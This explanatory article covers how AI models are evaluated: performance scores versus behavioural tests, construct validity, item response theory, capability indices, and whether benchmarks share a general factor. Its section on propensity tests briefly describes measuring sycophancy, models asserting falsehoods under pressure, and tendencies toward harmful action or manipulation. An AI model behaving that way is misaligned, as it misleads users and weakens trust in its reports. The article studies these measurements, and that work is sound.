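# Testing how a model behaves and testing how well it scores

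## What is the difference between a performance score and a test of behaviour?

Developers, researchers and regulators test AI models to find out what they can do and how they are likely to act. Most tests of language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and produce text in reply) give a performance score, which measures how often or how well the model succeeded on a set of tasks. Other tests borrow from psychology and record how the model approached a task, or which option it chose when several were available. The two kinds of test often use the same questions, so their results are easy to confuse.

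The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. In this example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player always cooperates. Another plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. With a partner that always cooperates, either player scores 30 points in ten rounds. Both also make the same moves, so an observer could not tell them apart even from the full record of play.

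If the partner defects once, in round five, the steady cooperator gets nothing for that round and finishes on 27. Tit for tat also gets nothing in round five, but in round six it defects against a partner that has gone back to cooperating, collects 5 points and finishes on 29. If the partner's one defection came in round ten instead, tit for tat would have no round left in which to copy it, and both players would finish on 27.

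The two-point gap shows that the players differ, but not how they differ. A player that is set to defect in round six, whatever its partner has done, also scores 29.

| Player | Points with a steady cooperator | Points with a partner that defects in round five | Round six with the steady cooperator | Round six with the partner that defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 27 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
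| Copies the last move | 30 | 29 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Defects in round six regardless | 32 | 29 | Defects | Defects |

An observer can identify the rules only by reading the last two columns together. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2014) pointed out that match results are always relative to the opponents. One remedy he described is to treat each opponent as a separate problem and average the results. The averages over these two partners are 28.5, 29.5 and 30.5, which puts the timetabled defector first, but an observer couldn't work out its timetable from its average.

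### The basic terms

A player's strategy is the rule or procedure that produces its choices, as distinct from how well those choices turn out. Language models can differ in strategy too. When a user disputes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, one model might work through the problem again, while another might adopt whatever option the user named last. If the user is right, both models may well end up with the correct answer.

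A behavioural metric is a number that describes how a model did a task rather than how well. One example is the share of its answers that a model changes after a user objects, whether those answers were right or wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, uses a similar metric: the fraction of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user insists on a different option. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

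Researchers usually call that fraction sycophancy, a term that covers more than the count. Sycophancy is a construct, meaning a property that people infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes it as a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of tracking the truth, under conditions that a tester can specify. A model might show the same tendency by praising a bad essay, where no exam question is involved.

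A latent trait is a construct that a statistical model treats as a hidden quantity that helps to cause the observed answers. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, for example, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) represent risk aversion as a position on a scale and estimate a language model's position from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The estimate also depends on the statistical model, so a different model of how choices arise could give a different position from the same answers.

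### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat it as a trait that, at higher levels, never lowers the chance of success on a task, although more skill at a task such as breaking into computers can seriously harm their owners. Knowledge of MMLU's subjects is a capability in this sense, and accuracy on the questions is evidence of it.

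A propensity is a model's tendency to act in a certain way when several actions are open to it, and a tendency that is too strong or too weak can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a model told to maximise expected money should take the second. An overly cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, and either can do so even after calculating the averages correctly.

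The distinction matters most when a model can do something harmful but usually does not. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a definition from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its example. GPT-3.5 could produce harmful or discriminatory text, but it usually refused politely when asked. Tests of capability and propensity would give opposite impressions of that model, and both would be accurate.

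*PropensityBench*, a set of safety tests, uses a narrower definition: the likelihood that a model would pursue harmful actions if it had the power to carry them out. It is hard to see how a model could have too little of that. The two definitions are compatible if we separate success at a task from good conduct. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system with strong communication skills that will succeed less often at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate, which a safety tester would consider a good result.

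Regulators also draw this distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice on AI safety requires providers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they look for sources of risk. One such propensity is a tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

Capability and propensity each make the other harder to measure. A capability test normally records a refusal as a failure, so the score mixes inability with reluctance. Tests of propensity have the opposite problem, because a model that has the facts wrong can state a falsehood without lying. MASK, an honesty benchmark used in *Strangers to Themselves*, deals with this by using statements on which the model has already shown its view when asked neutrally. A prompt then pressures the model to assert the opposite, and the benchmark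 measures how often the model does so. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly wrote easy questions so that a wrong choice would be more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of skill.

### From psychological testing to AI evaluation

Psychologists faced the problem of measuring hidden properties long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence should support a test before it is published. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test result as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They credited the idea's first formulation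 to a subcommittee of Meehl and R. C. Challman.

Much testing can do without constructs. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and have almost no relation to the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

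Such an argument depends on stated connections between the construct and things people can observe, and between the construct and other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl called these connections a nomological network, and they considered a construct inadmissible if no part of its network was linked to observation. They also expected a construct's meaning to change as its network grew. For example, Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, psychologists trusted the scale over those judgments. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and look for whatever was harming the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' opinion.

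AI researchers mostly had no need of this apparatus, because they built systems for particular jobs. Hernández-Orallo traced the habit to Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On that view an evaluator specifies the job and measures success at it. In symbols, the average performance of a system π over a set of tasks M is

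Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where μ is one task in the set, p(μ) is the weight or probability of that task, and E[R(π, μ)] is the result that the system obtains on it on average. The formula has no term for anything inside the system. Hernández-Orallo thought it fair to add that such tests often evaluate the designers, and that in a sense it was the team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue that beat Garry Kasparov.

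He proposed characterising systems by their abilities instead. He defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. In his terms, tasks are measuring instruments and abilities are constructs, which brings Cronbach and Meehl's problem into AI. He first drew this contrast in a 2014 lecture. The journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016; in print 2017), introduced the names that later writers use: task-oriented evaluation, which suits specialised systems, and ability-oriented evaluation, which suits general ones.

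*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, restates the reasoning. A narrow system is used in a known setting, so evaluators can match the test to it. A general system will meet situations that nobody tested, so to predict how it will cope, evaluators need to know about capacities that carry over, such as reasoning. When Hernández-Orallo made the argument, his examples of general systems included artificial pets, assistants and cognitive robots, and he conceded that the proposals for measuring abilities were far from settled and might even lead in the wrong direction. General-purpose language models have since made general systems the norm, which strengthens his reason for wanting ability tests but doesn't show that any particular ability test works.

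### Three questions that people run together

Critics of scores often make several complaints at once. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work at the company Evolutionairy AI, make two, which they support with argument but no experiment. They object that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a common scoring rule) produce a ranking when a profile would be more useful, and that benchmarks show what a model achieves but not its dispositions. Fixing one problem would not necessarily help with the other.

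Splitting a performance score into parts can make it more informative, but does not by itself make it a description of behaviour. MMLU accuracy broken down by subject gives 57 numbers, and each is still a performance score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' estimate of a model's risk aversion is a single number, but it describes a propensity. How many numbers a test yields depends on how much the evaluator aggregates the results.

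Whether a test measures performance or behaviour is a separate question from whether its items have a right answer. CeSIA's *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations*, a teaching text from a French centre for AI safety, says that capability tests often have clear criteria for success and failure, while propensity tests rely on comparing choices. This generally holds, but there are exceptions. A test that asks a model to choose between gambles measures a propensity, even though its items have a right answer if the aim is to maximise expected money.

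*Strangers to Themselves* sorts its nine evaluations along these lines. In four of them, the score depends only on the model's own response. In the capability test, it also depends on the MMLU answer key. Sycophancy falls between the two, because the key determines which answers are counted, but the score then depends only on whether the model sticks to them. The difference matters because the study asks models to forecast their own results. To forecast its accuracy on MMLU, a model must have some idea which of its answers are correct, so a poor forecast may reflect gaps in its knowledge of the subject as easily as a lack of self-knowledge.

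People can read a result as a fact about the test or about the model. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of medical questions correctly. Strictly, that result applies only to one model, one set of questions and one way of asking them. Saying that the model would get about 70% on other questions of this kind is a larger claim, but it still doesn't require a hidden trait. It requires a clear definition of the kind and a systematic sample from it, which Cronbach and Meehl discussed as content validity. Saying that the model knows a good deal of medicine is a claim about the model itself, with consequences for conversations that look nothing like an exam.

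*Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, argues that evaluators should start with the claim they want to make about a model. They should define the capability, then design the test and work out the uncertainty in what they infer. For language models, that uncertainty comes partly from which questions are chosen, but results also vary with small changes in wording, with context, and with the method the model uses to generate its answer. The proposal is demanding because evaluators would have to defend a definition before they could report a number. But anyone who uses a benchmark result to make a claim about a model's medical ability already relies on a definition, usually without writing it down.

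Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that a result applies to a particular version of a model with particular settings, tools and limits on computation. A claim about "the model" that omits those details covers systems that nobody tested. They also warn that evaluators may confuse a criterion, such as translation quality, with the metric that stands in for it, and then can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

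Capability indices, which combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one figure, blur the distinction between scores and traits. When their makers use item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the test taker's trait and the item's properties, they treat the figure as an estimate of a latent trait. It therefore needs the same kind of evidence as a measure of anxiety or risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that researchers have already applied the theory to AI systems in this way, estimating the difficulty of items or whole benchmarks together with the ability of the systems.

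### The two-parameter logistic model

One widely used formula in item response theory is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability that a test taker succeeds on an item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's level of the latent trait, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is always positive and describes how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, so an item's difficulty is the trait level at which a test taker has an even chance of success.

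If a model has ability θ = 1 and an item has difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2, then a(θ − b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. On a harder item with b = 1.5 and the same discrimination, a(θ − b) is −1 and the probability falls to about 0.27. If both items had a discrimination of 1, the probabilities would be about 0.62 and 0.38, and the evaluator would learn less from a right or wrong answer.

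An evaluator normally sees the answers but not θ, and so has to work backwards from the answers to estimate it. Suppose the model solves the easier item and fails the harder one, with a = 2 for both. If θ is 1, the probability of this result is 0.73 × (1 − 0.27), or about 0.53. If θ is 0 or 2, it is about 0.26. The best estimate is therefore 1, although two answers are very weak evidence and values well above or below 1 remain plausible. The evaluator also needs values for a and b. These traditionally come from the results of a population of test takers, so one model's estimate depends partly on which others took the test.

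The formula in effect weights each right answer by its item's discrimination, so two models with the same number of right answers can receive different estimates of θ. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1. An estimate also doesn't prove that a single trait produced the answers, because the formula gives some value of θ for almost any mixture of right and wrong answers, including one that came from several unrelated strategies.

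The curve also rises throughout, so a higher θ always means a better chance of success. That suits capabilities as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define them, but it cannot describe the three gambles, where the chance of picking the $30 option rises with caution and then falls. For propensities, they add an upper limit to the formula, so that the chance of success falls again when the tendency is too strong. As that limit approaches infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary curve.

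## How are single capability scores built, and what do they tell us?

Forecasters and buyers want a single capability score because individual benchmarks don't stay useful for comparing models. Within a few months or years of a benchmark's release, the leading models often answer nearly everything on it correctly, so their scores are too close to distinguish them. Its replacement may be so hard that older models score close to zero, which leaves no useful test for comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by estimating a latent trait from whatever results exist. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, takes a weighted average over a fixed set of tests and changes the set periodically.

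### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. They take the curve of the two-parameter logistic model and put a whole benchmark where that model has a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The score is the fraction of the benchmark that the model gets right. C is the model's capability (θ in the item model), and D is the benchmark's difficulty (b). The slope α replaces the discrimination a and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

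The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using a third model tested on both. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1 and the older one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty of 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so B's capability is 2. B also scores 27% on the newer benchmark, which puts B one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. Model C was tested only on the newer benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3.

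Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer has to estimate them all at once. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to shrink the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the rest of the data.

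The scale takes its zero point and unit from WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles, which is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's predicted score on WinoGrande is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−capability)). OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an estimated capability of 2.65, which gives a predicted score of about 93%. The original GPT-4, at 1.60, should get about 83%. On an imaginary benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, the predictions would be 66% and 40%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of about 26 percentage points on the harder benchmark, compared with 10 on WinoGrande.

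Epoch AI publishes the results on a more convenient scale, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the Claude anchor is the June 2024 version, which has a raw capability of 1.81, then 0.84 raw units equal 20 index points, and GPT-4 scores about 125. The anchor values are arbitrary, and Epoch may revise them. The index has no maximum. Epoch refits all the data together, so new results can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

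Some estimates are less reliable than others. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly all models so far score on the flat bottom of the curve. Real scores also don't always run from 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, and mistakes in the answer key can make a perfect score impossible. And because the method uses benchmark averages rather than answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

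### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

To build a weighted average, someone chooses the tests, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. This requires no theory of a hidden trait. Version 5.0.1 of the index from Artificial Analysis has nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each counting for 25%. Raschka's (2026) catalogue of language-model designs lists category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0. The match won't always be so close, because Artificial Analysis freezes one input when it adds a model.

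That input comes from AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its result is an Elo rating, also used in chess, which rises with wins in head-to-head comparisons. To include the rating in an average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,000 therefore gets 0.25, and because the test has a weight of 15%, this adds 3.75 points to the total. With a different divisor, the same performance would add a different amount.

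The weights also determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Accuracy on a set of factual questions counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination on the same questions counts for 5%, so one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets two more points of hallucination. Whether a model guesses or admits ignorance is largely a matter of propensity, so this capability score partly reflects behaviour, and a reader can't separate that part from the total.

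Changing the tests changes the number even if the model stays the same. If a test with a 10% weight on which a model scores 90% is replaced with one on which it scores 40%, the model loses five index points. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a scientific reasoning test that the leading models had saturated, and added harder material. The next version, Artificial Analysis 4.3, added a harder edition of a coding test and a new test of business workflows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on that version. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 57 on a later page.

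The gaps between models can also change from version to version. A launch-week summary, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, put Astra's performance on the index close to that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, Astra scored 53 and Sol scored 47. The new tests are the most likely reason, although Artificial Analysis also revises individual results. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. A fixed set of tests also leaves many models without a score. In Raschka's snapshot of 2 November 2026, 87 of the 110 models in the catalogue had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0. Epoch's method handles missing scores better, but it relies on the assumption that one trait explains all the scores.

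### Do the benchmarks share a general factor?

Psychologists have argued over a similar assumption since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this by proposing a general factor, now described as a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

Epoch AI looked for the same pattern in language models by comparing how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. A rank correlation of 1 means the two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in Epoch's account of the analysis), the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also compared pairs of benchmarks within a category, such as mathematics, with pairs from different categories. The medians were 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch is inconsistent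 about which belongs to which group. Either way, the subject of the tests made little difference. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so any single correlation could be quite inaccurate.

Other researchers have asked how much of the variation in test scores a single dimension can explain. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, or factor analysis, which first tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on published results as background to a new set of cognitive tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked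 the general factor over time and also reports the figure Ilić and Gignac obtained in 2024. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models from a public leaderboard.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components | About half of all variance |
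| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% of all variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | About 66% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% of all variance |
| Kearns | Open models | 19 tasks from one benchmark | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |

Every study found a dominant dimension, but ranking or averaging the percentages would be misleading, partly because they are not all shares of the same total. Kearns's 72%, for example, is a share of the variance that his factors jointly explain, which excludes variance specific to a single task.

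The share of variance that the first principal component explains also depends on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. When r is 0.73, this is 78% for five tests and 75% for 17. When r is zero, it is 20% for five tests and 6% for 17, so the minimum is higher for a smaller set of tests. The share is largely another way of stating the average correlation. For example, Krakauer found a mean correlation of 0.90 among four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024. The formula gives 92.5% for these figures, and he reports a first component of 92%.

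The choice of models probably has the most influence on how strongly tests correlate. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the link nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, to the far stronger o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, and almost any two tests will correlate across a range that wide. Epoch makes the same point about its own correlations. Its results for one benchmark go back to GPT-2 XL, from 2019, while another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so that benchmark's scores can correlate less with the rest.

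The analyses also differ in how they handle missing scores. Krakauer kept only models with all five scores, while Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which can affect the correlations the analysis is meant to measure. Krakauer notes that a first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. For all these reasons, his 90% doesn't show that language models have a more general intelligence than people do.

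### One underlying ability or many trained at once

Epoch's analysis also found a second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", though its statistical significance was borderline. It is uncorrelated with general capability by construction, so it identifies models that do better on some tests and worse on others than their overall level would suggest. Models with high values tended to do well at operating a computer and completing long series of actions, but poorly on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

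The component's name is a joke, but the component is relevant to why a general factor exists. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, because customers want all of those abilities, so developers work on all of them and the scores rise together.

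Psychologists face the same difficulty in human testing. Krakauer distinguishes a psychometric general factor, a regularity in scores, from a psychological one, a real capacity that would cause that regularity. Critics of Spearman such as Godfrey Thomson accepted the regularity but attributed it to the many small processes that any two mental tests share. In language models, it could also arise because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and their developers all work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

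Epoch takes Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Krakauer's figures by period also support this view. With four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. But the later figure comes from four models, and he says that so few cannot confirm a second factor. I would put more weight on Epoch's passing remark that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to if improvement in one area carried over freely to the rest.

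To learn more, Epoch suggests giving models an unusual test that they have not met in training and checking whether the results follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something fairly close to this. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with people and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the missing cell in a three-by-three grid of patterns, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). With only ten models, neither figure is precise. The tests are also classics, so the models may well have read about them in training.

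### Model size as a rival explanation

Language models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor might mostly reflect model size. Kearns tested this on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each task's scores from parameter counts alone and correlated the parts of the scores that size didn't predict. The average fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained.

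Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor (R² = 0.47). Kearns calls the factor a proxy for size, which is a strong reading when more than half the variation is unexplained. Still, the correlation is a good reason not to treat the factor as a pure measure of ability.

As a remedy he proposes a structured capabilities model, which gives size a place of its own:

capability = w · log(n) + error

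score = L₁ · capability₁ + L₂ · capability₂ + … + error

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on a given capability, and each L is the degree to which a task depends on that capability. A tenfold increase in size raises the predicted capability by 2.3w, whatever the starting size. The error term allows a model's capability to be higher or lower than its size predicts. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

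The dominant factor was replaced by two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. However, Kearns got nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he transformed the scores but left size out. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to have caused the change, and the new factors still tracked size about as closely as the old one had. Two statistical criteria that penalise complexity favoured the version with size, while four measures of plain fit favoured the version without it.

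Kearns also tested how well the estimates predict results on new tasks. He held out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his model. The last two figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms, but both are far below the first, so results on other tasks seem to carry information that parameter counts miss. Applying the remedy to the leading commercial models would be difficult, because their developers mostly keep parameter counts secret.

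### What the scores can support

A single score per model can reproduce much of a table of benchmark results. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the actual ones and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to those same results, so these figures show how well the index summarises the data more than how well it forecasts. The index also agreed well with an outside measure, METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

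The formula's errors can show where a model is stronger or weaker than its general score suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general score. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

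Rankings are reliable only when the gaps between scores are large. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 raw units of one another when the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated the whole group. Differences that small could easily come from which benchmarks each model was tested on. Developers also choose which results to report, and some train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch tries to offset the selective reporting with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but training aimed at a benchmark can still inflate a score.

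The index was built to track long-run trends, where it has an advantage over any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. When they ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend investigating further when the method detects an acceleration.

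Claims about speed also assume that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% is worth one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data just as well but would space the models differently. If every benchmark may have a curve of its own shape, the scores establish only the order of the models.

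The same post says that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, so we can safely say that GPT-5 is well ahead of GPT-4. The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed depends more on the curve being right.

A single capability score leaves out much of what a buyer or a safety tester wants to know. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude did better on office projects and scientific programming, while Astra did better on terminal tasks and business workflows. Claude cost an average of $7.63 per task, and Astra cost $3.26. The score also doesn't show how either model reached its answers, or what it would do when given a choice that isn't scored.

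### Why human IQ norms do not carry over

Epoch compares its index to an IQ test. The two are statistically similar, since both reduce many results to one number on a scale with an arbitrary zero, but their scores mean different things. IQ testers set norms by giving the test to a large sample of people, ranking the results, and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of people. A model that scores 130 on Epoch's index is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

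Norms for models would need a population of models, which is hard to define. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, since developers design each one to improve on its predecessors. Release schedules would affect the norms too. If a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, a hundred strong models would join the population and the other models' percentiles would drop.

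The alternative is to give a model a human test and look up its score in a table of human scores. That assumes the test is hard for the model in the same ways as it is for people, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that it often isn't. People averaged 81% on the picture version of Raven's matrices, while nine people averaged about 43% on a multiple-choice version written in symbols. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. GPT-5 scored 54% on the multiple-choice written version, above the human average. Switching from multiple choice to free answers raised GPT-5's score to about 61% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 56% to 39%.

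A memory test showed a similar mismatch. The test taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid boxes already ruled out. People made most of their mistakes by forgetting, and scored about 0.98 out of 1 once they could see a record of their moves. The models had that record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information.

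Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found the same conditions hard as people did, to about the degree that people agree with one another. The other eight models showed no such agreement or tended towards the opposite pattern. The same model could rank very differently among people depending on whether its IQ came from the picture test or the written test. IQ is informative about a person because it is linked to success at school or work, but those links come from studies of people and may not hold for a model with the same score.

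## How can a model's choices reveal its strategy?

To find out which strategy a player follows, a researcher needs situations in which the likely strategies lead to different choices. Tit for tat and steady cooperation, for example, lead to different choices only after a partner defects. Cognitive psychologists design many of their experiments to create such situations. They work out which choice each candidate strategy would produce in each situation, then estimate a parameter, a number in a statistical model, from the pattern of the participant's choices.

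A puzzle about two urns shows how the estimate works. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. Someone spins a wheel with six sections marked F and four marked J, then draws a red ball from the chosen urn. Before the draw, the odds that the urn is F are 1.5 to 1. A red ball is four times as likely to come from F as from J, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86 that the ball came from F.

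Suppose a model answers 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1. It may have used the wheel correctly and given the ball half its proper weight (1.5 × 4^0.5 = 3), or it may have ignored the wheel and given the ball about 79% of its weight (4^0.79 ≈ 3). A wheel with five sections for each urn tells these apart. Half weight on the ball now predicts an answer of 0.67, while ignoring the wheel still predicts 0.75. With enough puzzles of this kind, a researcher can estimate both weights from the formula

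log(answer odds) = β₀ + β₁ · log(wheel odds) + β₂ · log(ball odds)

Here β₁ is the weight on the wheel, β₂ is the weight on the ball, and β₀ is any constant bias towards one urn. Ideal reasoning gives β₁ = β₂ = 1, but people tend to give both less weight.

### Seven psychology experiments for language models

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave this puzzle and six other psychology experiments to 35 language models. They calculated ten behavioural metrics from the answers, plus a separate performance score for six of the experiments. They rescaled all the metrics and scores so that 0 matches random choice and 1 matches the average person. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still run the experiments on newer models.

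In each experiment, a text prompt described a situation, the model answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers added the choice and its outcome to the next prompt. On the urn puzzle, the models put much more weight on the wheel than on the ball.

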